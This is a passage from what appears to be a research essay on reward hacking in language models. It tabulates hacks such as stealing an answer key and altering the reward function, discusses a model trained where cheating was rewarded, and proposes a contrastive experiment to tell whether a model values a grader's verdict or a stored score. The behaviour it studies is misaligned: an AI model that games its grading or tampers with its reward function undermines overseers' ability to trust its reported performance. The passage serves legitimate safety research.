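| Steals an answer key | Doing the task as intended | A good verdict, or a high stored number |
| Alters the reward function | Scoring well by the original function | A high output from the new function, a high stored number, or reinforcement of its present behaviour |

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, has no reason to make the alteration in the last row. If a model makes it in pursuit of a settled goal, that goal must lie further along the chain. But the model may have no settled goal. Hacker-Opus was trained on tasks where cheating was rewarded, so it could have picked up a habit of interfering with whatever produced its score. The contrastive method was designed to distinguish habits from beliefs, but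 the published accounts of it do not include a test on reward functions.

The two approaches could be combined. Let *V* be the grader's verdict and *N* the number that the computer stores. One copy of a model would learn that the verdict favours single quotation marks, but that a fault in the equipment stores a high number for double ones. The other copy would learn the reverse. If *f* is the use of single quotation marks, the gap becomes

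$$R(V_f,N_{\neg f})-R(V_{\neg f},N_f)$$

A positive gap would suggest that the model cares about the verdict, and a negative gap that it cares about the stored number. But a negative gap could also come from a model that wanted the training program to reinforce its behaviour, so another pair of copies would have to learn that the program does not use what the computer stores.

The test would be informative only if the model distinguished a verdict from the record of that verdict. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably when it reasoned about passing a test.
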